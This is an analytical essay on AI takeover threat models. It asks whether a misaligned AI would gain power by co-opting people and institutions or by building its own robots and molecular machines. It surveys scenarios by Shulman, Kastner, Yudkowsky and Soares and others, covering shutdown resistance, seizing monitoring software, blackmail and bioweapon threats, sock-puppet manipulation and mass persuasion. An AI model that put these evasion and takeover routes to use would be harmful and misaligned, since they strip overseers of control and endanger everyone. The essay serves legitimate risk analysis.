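# Would a capable AI pursue its goals through human institutions or build its own means?

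## What the question means

Artificial intelligence systems are software that runs on chips in buildings people own, power and repair, and they affect the physical world mostly through people's actions. Researchers who study the risks of AI worry that a very capable system could pursue a goal nobody meant it to have and gain enough power to keep people from correcting it. Such a system would need money, labour, equipment and some safety from shutdown. It could get these from existing companies, governments and workers, or try to build robots, factories and power plants that it alone controls. Words such as "want" and "prefer", when applied to an AI, describe what it reliably acts to bring about, without implying anything about whether it has feelings.

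### Misalignment and the pull towards power

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want it to do. A misaligned system pursues goals that they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes two ways a system can become misaligned. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but the systems were not right more often. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This definition of misalignment is broad. Thorstad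 (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. The relevant cases here are those in which the unintended goal outweighs whatever regard the system has for people staying in charge.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals share the same useful means, so an AI with a stray goal would tend to seek resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts Omohundro's 2008 argument that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stay on until the game ends, because it can't win if it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this reasoning as a general thesis. In *AI Takeover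 and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses the word "power" for roughly this kind of means, which helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, and gives money as his first example.

Philosophers disagree about how strong a conclusion the argument supports. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to analyse agents with randomly selected desires and found biases milder than a general drive for power, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping their existing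 desires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, and that extreme power would help with many of those goals.

Experiments on shutdown have not settled the question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The resistance therefore looks more like an attempt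 to finish the task than an attempt to stay running, though it still prevented the shutdown.

Even someone who accepts the whole argument for power-seeking can't infer from it which kind of power an AI would pursue. Money, a loyal government ministry and a robot factory would all count as power.

### What software lacks

An AI system has no hands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect capable robots to solve this eventually, but they think that until then an AI would probably act through people or through simple remote-controlled machines such as drones. An AI also has no legal standing, so a person or firm has to sign leases, own companies and sue suppliers for it. Salib and Goldstein have proposed giving AIs legal rights, an idea that *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) takes up. How much money an AI can spend depends on the permissions its deployers grant,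 and if it tries to get past them, it may face identity checks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* listed passing such checks to rent computing power among the steps that models could not yet reliably complete.

The upkeep that AI hardware needs is easy to underrate. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that in clusters of 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which many large AI models run, something fails every 15 to 18 minutes, or 80 to 96 times a day. When one machine in a synchronised training job stops, thousands of others often sit idle. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many of those failures needed a repair by the vendor. The electricity comes from a grid that other people run. AI Impacts, a research group, observes that much of the knowledge behind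 power grids and chip factories is local and unwritten, and that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

The last item is protection from whoever controls the building or the accounts, since they can cut the power or revoke the AI's access. An AI could in principle buy everything else on the list, but no supplier sells protection from its customers' governments or from the supplier itself.

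### From buying a service to doing without people

Co-option means gaining the use of an existing organisation's people, money, authority or equipment for one's own ends. An AI's own means are robots, factories, power supply or other equipment that it controls and can run without human cooperation. Handover happens when people give AI systems authority because they benefit from doing so, without the AI having planned to obtain it.

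Handover belongs in the discussion because people can end up disempowered, unable to steer what happens to them, without a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar idea, "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until their own control is only nominal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition under which people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

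Working through human institutions and building its own means lie on one scale for an AI. Suppose an AI wants a particular data centre to keep running, perhaps because the AI itself runs there. It could buy a service, hire people, advise those who decide, control an organisation or do without people altogether. With each step, other people have less say over whether the work continues.

A capable AI could start by ordering physical work from Equinix, a company that rents out data-centre space and sells a service for customers who cannot be on site. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists what its technicians will do at any hour: install and replace equipment, run cables, restart a server, and move a delivery from the loading dock. A customer can order a single job or a recurring one. The AI would need an account, a means of payment and somebody's name on the contract. It would have no authority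 over the technician, and Equinix could refuse the order.

Hiring staff gives an AI more than buying services does, because people who come to a site every day learn its quirks and take instructions that no standard service covers. But staff also ask who they are working for, and qualified people are scarce. In the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), more than half of the respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs.

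An AI adviser can get things done without staff of its own if people follow its advice. HardwareDx, a system that Wen and colleagues built at Google, uses test results and the layout of a broken machine to identify the faulty part from more than a hundred replaceable ones. It then prescribes a repair, which a technician performs. Over six months of use in more than 50 clusters, it cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and by 16.1% on machines with Google's own chips. HardwareDx is a narrow diagnostic model, and nothing suggests that it has aims of its own, but it occupies the position that an adviser with aims would want. People routinely follow its prescriptions because it is usually right, and expert technicians take over the diagnosis only after several repairs have failed.

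At the next step, the AI would decide the budget, whom to hire and whether the site stays open, while people still did the repairs. The organisation would look the same as before. People have also taken control of organisations in this way, which is known as capture. Cotra and Lee discuss a more extreme case in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The AI would then need their bodies but very little of their expertise.

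To do without people, an AI would need far more than a robot that can replace broken disks. The robot's spare parts come from a factory, that factory's chips come from another, and the supply chain continues back to the mines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a test of complete independence, which asks whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings.

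An AI's position on the scale is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also notes that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, in which case working through people would be an early stage of building their own means. Handover can also move an AI along the scale without any effort by the AI. For example, Google gave HardwareDx its advisory role because the downtime figures justified it.

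### Delegation and what it hides

Every step except the last involves delegation, and economists usually explain what goes wrong with delegation as a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to do something on its behalf and cannot fully see how the agent does it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Jensen and Meckling's 1976 version, which divides the cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

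*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot observe whether a worker digs hard. Hard work finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth otherwise; with slack work the odds reverse. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to make an effort, so the owner pays the minimum, here zero, and expects a profit of 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead pays for the result, promising $100 for a $2,000 find, which in the example is just enough to make effort worthwhile, the expected profit rises to 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

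In the data centre, the problem also arises when people delegate to an AI. They can see that the machines are up but have little idea why the AI chose one repair over another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, giving the AI more freedom to act saves people the work of reviewing its decisions but lets more decisions go wrong. The law usually narrows such gaps in information by requiring human agents to disclose what they know. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that this duty is hard to extend to machines because how to establish what an AI system "knows" is an open scientific question.

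An AI that delegates work to people can have trouble monitoring them, just as people have trouble monitoring an AI. Discussions of AI manipulation tend to focus on the second problem. An AI cannot watch a data center technician in person, for example. Equinix will send photographs and serial numbers, and at some sites a customer can talk to the technician by video. This helps, but the technician may still cut corners, quit or mention the unusual customer to a colleague.

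The people who help an AI pursue a hidden goal may do so knowingly or unknowingly. An unknowing helper does the work as an ordinary job, without knowing its purpose. For example, an Equinix technician who replaces a disk for a misaligned AI is an unknowing helper, even if the technician learns that the customer is an AI, as long as the purpose of the work stays hidden. Knowing helpers need a motive for serving the AI's goal. The essay *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario in which an AI builds a political movement around itself, with followers ranging from true believers to opportunists. Knowing helpers may do things that no ordinary employee would do, but they can also confess. That risk is absent with unknowing helpers, but they will follow their employer's rules and stop working when invoices go unpaid.

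### Three questions and four views

Writers on this subject often merge three questions: which route an AI would prefer, which would succeed, and which people would notice. An AI might prefer robots but find that none can maintain a data centre. It might try to win over a company's directors, correctly judging this to be its best chance, and fail because one of them reveals the plan. Evidence about one question is also poor evidence about the others. A clumsy robot hand limits which routes can succeed but is not evidence of what an AI would prefer, and an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds does not show that a campaign of such persuasion would go unnoticed. The questions still affect each other, since an AI that expected one route to be discovered would have a reason to prefer another. In a handover, no AI is choosing a route, so the remaining questions are whether people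 would notice and whether they would mind.

The question has four competing answers. The first is that a capable AI would work through people and organisations, especially at intermediate capability, when it can influence people widely but cannot yet safely seize or replace physical infrastructure. The second is that it would build its own means and rely on people as little and as briefly as it could. The third is that people would hand over their institutions without being asked, so no AI would need a plan. The fourth is that an AI would bargain with people, comply with them, or try for power and fail.

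## The view that AI would work through people and organisations

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* makes the most detailed case for this view. It considers a hypothetical AI of intermediate capability and works out what that AI should do. The AI understands history, institutions and human psychology very well, and has long-term goals that its overseers would not let it pursue freely. It runs in one large data centre and could not copy itself elsewhere without losing much of its ability. The author calls it Toddler Shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

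### Too weak to win, too visible to hide

The author argues that an AI would reject any plan with even a small chance of ending in shutdown, because it can reach its goals only if it keeps running. Building a physical force would carry that risk. Before the AI had enough drones to defeat anyone, it would have a few, which would alarm people without stopping them from switching it off. The author writes that "no one is going to allow Toddler Shoggoth to build a drone factory". A biological laboratory would draw scrutiny for the same reason.

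The author doubts that an AI could protect itself by winning over only the few people who run it, although this looks easier than winning over many. The company could split unless all its leading figures were won over at about the same time. Even then, a legislature, an angry public or a hostile state could force a shutdown. The AI's best protection is therefore to make its shutdown "very undesirable to as large a group of human beings as possible".

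The author guesses that 25% to 30% of the public will take up new fanatical beliefs with little resistance, and in this scenario the AI starts with them. Institutions that gain from serving these people would adapt to them, and the upper classes would follow out of conviction or self-interest. The AI would offer the most devoted a faith, promise the middle class prosperity, and tell the powerful that they cannot win and may as well join. Companies would have little reason to interfere while the AI's popularity made them money, and democracies are reluctant to restrict speech. The underlying claim is that what people allow an AI to do depends on what they value, so an AI that changes their values can loosen the rules without breaking any.

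The figure of 25% to 30% comes from a general impression of history, not data, but the reasoning about force doesn't depend on it. A much smaller group could make a shutdown damaging if its members earned their living through the AI or ran something that would stop working without it.

The author concedes that the argument depends on two further conditions. The first is that AI doesn't make a sudden leap in capability, because an AI that could rapidly improve itself, or safely seize infrastructure, would have no use for a popular movement. Something would have to hold AI at intermediate capability for a long time, and the author suggests a dead end in the design of AI models or unusually effective containment. The second condition is that one system dominates. The author argues that this follows from the same obstacle, because if progress takes ever more computing power, only the largest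 data centres can run the most capable AI. That inference is weak because several companies own such data centres, and a rival's AI could expose the campaign or start its own. A comment below the essay adds that an international cap on the computing power used for training would also hold AI at this level, but with many developers at the cap and nobody far ahead.

### Money, threats and deals

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, described a harsher version in 2023, in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. His scenario starts with a computer security failure. AI systems take control of the servers they run on and the software that people use to monitor and retrain them, while people continue to receive good reports. If the AIs can wait, they need no human allies after that, because companies and governments will build automated factories and armies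 for their own reasons, and these machines will eventually stop taking orders. The AIs bargain with people if they have to act sooner, perhaps because newer models are about to replace them or somebody may discover what has happened. They then have great skill but almost no equipment, so they favour actions that take more knowledge than hardware.

AIs would begin by getting money. Shulman's example is the North Korean government, which steals funds from around the world. Patel objects that opening a bank account requires a physical person. Shulman grants that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not buy an army the size of a nation's, but says they would buy help. An AI could use a false identity to contact people online, including criminals, and hire them.

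An AI could also use threats. If it could make biological weapons, it would have the kind of deterrent that nuclear states have, and a government that learned of its misbehaviour would hesitate to destroy the server farms. Patel asks whether governments would rather lose most of their people than lose power for good. Shulman replies that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which the AI might even keep its promises. He doesn't think such a threat could be enough on its own to take over the world, but it could deter many of the measures that people would otherwise take. An AI could threaten leaders personally too.

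The AI could also offer technology that Shulman values at perhaps "as much as the planet", and countries that had fallen behind in AI might give a lot to catch up. In return, it could ask for sites, equipment and workers to build robots and server farms under its own control. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman answers that the AI could deliver some of the benefits at once, so its partner would not have to take everything on trust, and that each government would worry that another would accept the deal if it refused.

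Shulman thinks it plausible that by this stage "much of the work of subjugating humanity is done by human factions", each trying to come out ahead, as happened when local peoples joined the Spanish against the Aztecs. The AI would need fewer allies if it could make each one stronger. In the American-led wars in Iraq, he says, the ratio of losses in the initial fighting was around 100 to 1, largely because one side's weapons hit their targets. An AI that gave a small ally a similar advantage could make it too dangerous to attack, and the new factories could be built on the ally's territory.

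When Patel brings up AI propaganda that destroys a country's morale, Shulman replies that "None of that is a magic weapon". He says that people resist persuasion and that it would be one tool among several. This makes his account more robust than one that depends on mass conversion, since a government can take a deal without believing anything the AI says about itself. But his account is only partly an example of working through people, because the AIs have already beaten the software meant to restrain them before they approach anybody, and they mostly want their allies to help them build their own equipment.

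### Allies, advisers and a chief executive

In a Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic steps to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI had caused the trouble or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it. An AI agent in a safety evaluation set a small precedent when it invented a user to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

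This kind of confusion would protect even an AI with hardly any supporters. People who can't tell who is at fault may oppose a shutdown because they distrust the government that orders it.

Christiano does not expect an AI to rely on allies alone. In the scenario that Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, then of the internet's infrastructure, and then overthrows the US government. In Patel's later interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance that developers will have superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. At that pace an AI would have no time to convert a quarter of the public, and little need to. It could still benefit from confusion, because it might need only a short delay in the government's response.

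Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that many of the most likely early routes to AI takeover would depend heavily on superhuman persuasion. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best people in several important respects, such as an AI that outdoes Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch also counts changing what people expect of each other as persuasion, which can make a false belief come true. For example, if each general wrongly believes that all the others support a coup, they may all join it.

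Linch places current AI between expert and peak human level in laboratory tests of persuasion, but only between the median person and the median professional in real settings. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. In a note added before publication, Linch also judges it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion will arrive ahead of fully automated AI research. If AI systems can run AI research before they can outmanoeuvre the best politicians, they may pass through intermediate capability before they are good enough with people to achieve much through them.

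An AI might not need superhuman skill, however, if people had good reasons to listen to it. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that most persuasion works by finding something that benefits both sides and showing the other person true evidence of the benefit. He compares the persuader to a financial trader who buys from one person, sells to another and keeps a small margin, leaving everyone better off. An AI with a hidden goal could recruit people through offers that were truthful but left out their purpose, so checking each statement would not reveal it.

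*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies similar reasoning to government. In its example, a politician dismisses an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report, letters from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to confirm it, though each traces back in some way to the same AI. The politician has learned to trust the AI and has no special reason to doubt it now. The essay argues only that an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Officials who checked everything would also work more slowly than rivals who did not.

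*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI should be able to take over a country by helping a person who wants to, because dictators have done it without superhuman abilities. More realistically, the AI would back several such people and give more support to those who made progress. Its first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who in the author's opinion already expect AI to turn out well and whose products write code and hold conversations all over the world. The author does not expect events to go this way, because a superintelligence would probably have faster options, and offers the scenario only as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

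In Alex Kastner's 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of a leading AI company fears in July 2027 that the government will push him aside. He uses an unmonitored AI model, with several safeguards switched off on a pretext, to make the company's next models secretly loyal to him. The government sets up an oversight committee, but the loyal AI is already advising its members, who persuade the government to merge the rival American projects into his company's. The AI also writes his speeches, improves his standing on social media and quietly sabotages his opponents at important moments. A politician close to him wins the presidency in 2028 and appoints him special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him, and by the end he makes the president's decisions.

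The AI in this scenario is aligned and serves the chief executive throughout. Kastner assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend but cannot reliably check what goals a system has. The scenario also bears on misaligned AI, because Kastner remarks at the end that an AI that was exploiting the chief executive and would later turn on him would look "basically identical from the outside". He would give the same speeches, have the same allies and be just as confident that the system was his.

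In a comment, Kastner says that an earlier draft ended in a military coup. He dropped the coup after deciding that an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the armed forces could probably get the same result by gentler means. He suspects that an AI with the skill of a top human politician could achieve a lot if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all. He adds that it helps to start with a man who already has power and prestige.

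Forethought's work on human power grabs gives a reason for doubt. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a total probability of about 8% to routes led by an AI company's leader alone, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The estimate is low mainly because the company's own government can see its power growing and stop it. Kastner's colleagues guessed between 2% and 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator, given that no AI takes over first, so the two estimates don't really conflict. These numbers are all largely gut feeling. Still, nonplus estimates that most of the risk involves a head of government, which suggests that an AI choosing a person to work through might do better with someone who already governs.

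### The argument they share

These accounts differ a good deal in plot, but most of their reasoning fits into five premises and a conclusion.

1. For some time, a capable AI can influence people widely but still depends on them and cannot overpower them.
2. If people saw it assembling a physical force during that time, they would stop it.
3. People and organisations already have the money, authority and equipment that it lacks, and enough of them will help for reasons of their own.
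4. People are slower to notice an AI's influence over them than a build-up of equipment, and find it harder to undo.
5. The AI can turn their help into power that it keeps even if they change their minds.

So an AI that wanted power during that time would do best to start with people and organisations.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* relies on premises 1 and 2, that an AI would be weak for a long time and that nobody would let it build a drone factory. It also needs premise 4, because the movement has to grow before anyone decides to end it. Shulman relies on premise 3, that people will deal with an AI out of greed or fear. He hardly needs premise 4, because the AIs he describes make some of their threats openly. Christiano's lecture supports premise 4 for a different reason, which is that people may notice that something is badly wrong and still not agree on whom to stop.

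Linch and Binder support premise 3. Linch argues that AI could become better than any human at influencing people, and Binder argues that people would often help it out of ordinary self-interest. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* supports premises 3 and 5 with the example of dictators, who found followers and, once in power, could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed.

Kastner relies on premise 4, and his scenario shows that the conclusion may hold even if premise 1 fails. By late 2028, his AI has hidden access to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and could probably mount a coup, but it works through politics to avoid the turmoil and resistance a coup would cause. If Kastner is right, an AI might prefer to work through human institutions well after it had stopped needing them. This claim is much stronger than the one about intermediate capability, and it depends on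 a judgement about which kind of takeover is less trouble.

### Whether winning people over is any safer

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* considers the objection that an AI too afraid of shutdown to build drones should also fear being caught running a political movement. It answers that people watch for overt threats and pay less attention to changes in belief. It argues that there must be some low-risk move that would shift opinion slightly. The AI could use the resulting support to loosen its restrictions a little, reach more people and repeat the process.

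The reply has some force, because a drone factory clearly shows that something has gone wrong, while an AI with millions of devoted users looks like a successful product, and nobody has settled how much popularity would justify switching it off. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the essay's premise that the AI rejects any plan with even a small chance of shutdown. A years-long campaign of many slightly risky steps has more than a small chance of going wrong somewhere. The argument is stronger as a comparison of risks. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, since developers replace old models with new ones. Working through people then only has to be safer than the alternatives. The essay gives reasons to think it is, but does not show by how much.

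The essay says little about how easily a developer could monitor such an AI. A human agitator can speak to followers in private, but an AI confined to one data centre speaks to everybody through its developer's computers, where the developer can read what it writes. In each of the longer scenarios, this obstacle is gone before the campaign begins. Shulman's AIs have taken over the monitoring software, Kastner's chief executive has the relevant safeguards switched off, and Toddler Shoggoth's company is making too much money to object. The case for working through people is therefore strongest where the developer cannot or does not want to look, and much weaker where independent people read the logs and can act on what they find.

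Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent his scenario more easily than it could prevent misalignment, by requiring early transparency and tamper-proof oversight of everyone at an AI company, including the chief executive.

### Whether the helpers would stay loyal

One difficulty for an AI that works through people is that they have plans of their own. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a friend's view that there is mostly "an efficient market for power", in which easy gains do not last because others notice them and compete. Society also adapts to new tricks, unlike software, so anyone who gains unusual influence can expect resistance. The paper counters that revolutions are common and that some dictators have held power until they died. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one.

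That answers the claim that nobody can take power, but an AI working through others also has to keep control of whoever takes it. A government could accept its technology and then seize the servers. A chief executive could lose his nerve and tell the authorities everything. Backing several people at once, as the essay proposes, protects the AI if one of them fails, but they may fight each other, and anyone who fails is a possible witness.

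The AIs in Shulman's scenario would reduce the number of people who could talk by making a few allies very strong, but this would also give each ally more bargaining power. A state that hosts an AI's only safe server farm can demand more from the AI or cut the power. The AI could deter this with threats only if it could carry them out after losing the servers, which would require equipment somewhere else.

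Competition among the helpers can also work in the AI's favour. The deal that Shulman describes is attractive to a lagging state partly because a rival might take it, and the cautious official in the essay on government loses ground to colleagues who trust their AI. In both cases people give in because they expect others to. If the people an AI approaches can report the offer and count on others to refuse it, the AI loses one of its best arguments.

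Other AI systems might make that easier. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and keeping a government's AI from coordinating across departments through a large shared memory. The author is not sure this would be enough, because AIs with different goals might still collude, and an official whose two AI advisers contradicted each other might pick a favourite.

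However, an AI might need its human helpers to stay loyal only until robots could replace them. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asks what an AI would do with its new power if it could not run civilisation without people. Another answers that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run things by themselves, and then take over.

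## The view that AI would build its own means

The second view holds that a sufficiently capable AI would rely on human helpers only briefly, until robots could replace them, or not at all, because people are slow and unreliable. They need sleep, and any of them may refuse an instruction or tell somebody about it. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, observes that the most dangerous physical actions currently need several people to agree. Robots that could repair themselves and fight would remove that need.

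Supporters of this view disagree about what the AI would build. Some expect molecular machines, far smaller and faster than anything people can make today. Others expect enormous numbers of fairly ordinary robots and factories.

### Molecular machines

The case for molecular machines began as an argument about speed, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. If it could act only through people, it would spend nearly all its time waiting, so it would have a strong reason to get what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, equipment that acts on the world at closer to the AI's own speed. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble other machines, including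 copies of themselves, from molecules. He thought a powerful enough intelligence might need only a short time, by human standards, to develop it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided an AI takeover into phases. Once the AI has improved itself well beyond human ability, it enters a covert preparation phase, in which it hides what it can do and appears cooperative. It may persuade people to give it access or to do things for it. The overt implementation phase begins when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could take power by hijacking politics or manipulating financial markets, but he thought this might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build infrastructure working at molecular speed.

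By 2022, people had almost no role in the imagined plan. In the essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described the least he would expect of a very powerful AI that did not care whether people lived. It would order what it needed from commercial suppliers and get someone to do a small job. These people would not know they were helping an AI, and it would need them only briefly.

The evidence that such machines are possible comes mostly from biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and can double in number in less than a day. Every living cell also contains ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to build proteins, and this same basic equipment produces organisms as different as porcupines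 and fruit flies.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an engineer could do much better than nature. Evolution can only make small changes to existing designs, and each change has to be useful by itself. One nerve from a giraffe's brain to its nearby throat runs down the whole neck and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet, because it follows a route that made sense in the giraffe's fish ancestors. Proteins are also weak, since the forces that hold them in their folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Evolution could work with proteins because small mutations often leave them usable, but a designer who planned ahead could choose stronger materials.

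This makes a good case that better molecular machines are possible, but it doesn't show that an AI could develop them quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares address speed separately. They expect a superintelligence running on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they don't think physical experiments would delay it much. The claim about experiments is the weakest step, because faster thinking doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who also expect AI to speed up technological progress enormously, think progress would accelerate less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. One reply is that experiments on very small things can be short, and that an AI could run many at once.

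In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined Yudkowsky's proposal of "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. titotal found that the research behind the idea was a small field consisting mostly of computer simulations, and that nobody had built such a structure atom by atom in a laboratory. In another essay, titotal argued that simulations could not replace laboratory work, because exact quantum calculations become unmanageable as the number of atoms grows and the usual approximations introduce errors that only experiments reveal. In *For FAI*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, a writer with some experience in materials science complained that advocates glossed over the physics and asked why this one possible future got so much attention.

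In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the technologies they name are speculative. They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits of physics, whatever form it took. This reply defends the general idea against titotal's criticism, since living cells already copy themselves and an AI could start by modifying them. But it doesn't answer the point about experiments. If an AI needed five years of laboratory work, people would have to run the laboratories for that time unless it had robots to do so.

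### Three years among people, then a week

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a long fictional scenario that ends with molecular machines, but nearly all of it takes place among human companies and workers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic develops an AI called Sable and releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of itself and gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms.

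The AI spends the next two months gathering resources. It takes freelance jobs, using generated video to get through the interviews, and it befriends lonely people, influences lobbyists and supplies tools to criminals. A human go-between sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. After another three months, its main concern is rival AI projects, which it sabotages partly by causing scandals and turning researchers against their employers.

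Sable next causes a deadly epidemic through a human laboratory. It does not try to kill everyone, because it still needs the infrastructure that people maintain. It uses its own models to work out the treatments, so it can influence who survives. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

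About three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It then develops its first molecular factories in roughly a week.

Until then, Sable's main problem is that it can't make itself smarter without risking a change in its goals. This is the same alignment problem its developers faced, and Sable still depends on people while it looks for a solution. If the problem were easy, the AI might stop depending on people almost at once. If it were very hard, the AI might stay at intermediate capability for years, and the case for working through institutions would apply throughout.

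In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped almost directly to the molecular machines. The only part of the story they present as a prediction is that people lose. They compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be sure of the result without knowing the moves. The comparison is a reasonable argument about who wins, but it gives much less guidance on which route the AI would take, because the route corresponds to the moves, which they say they can't predict.

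### Robots that build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could make industry independent of human labor. Factories already use machines for much of their work, but the machines still need people, so adding machines without adding people eventually stops helping. That limit would disappear if AI could do the thinking and robots could do the manual work. Robots would extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants that the next robots needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

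They illustrate the speed with automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. Overall, they estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months. They think the peak rate might be a doubling in days or weeks, since fruit flies in ideal conditions can double their total mass in under a week.

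Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, starts from existing equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that had gone into more equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Running factories day and night under very good AI management might cut the time to about a year or less. By comparison, the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

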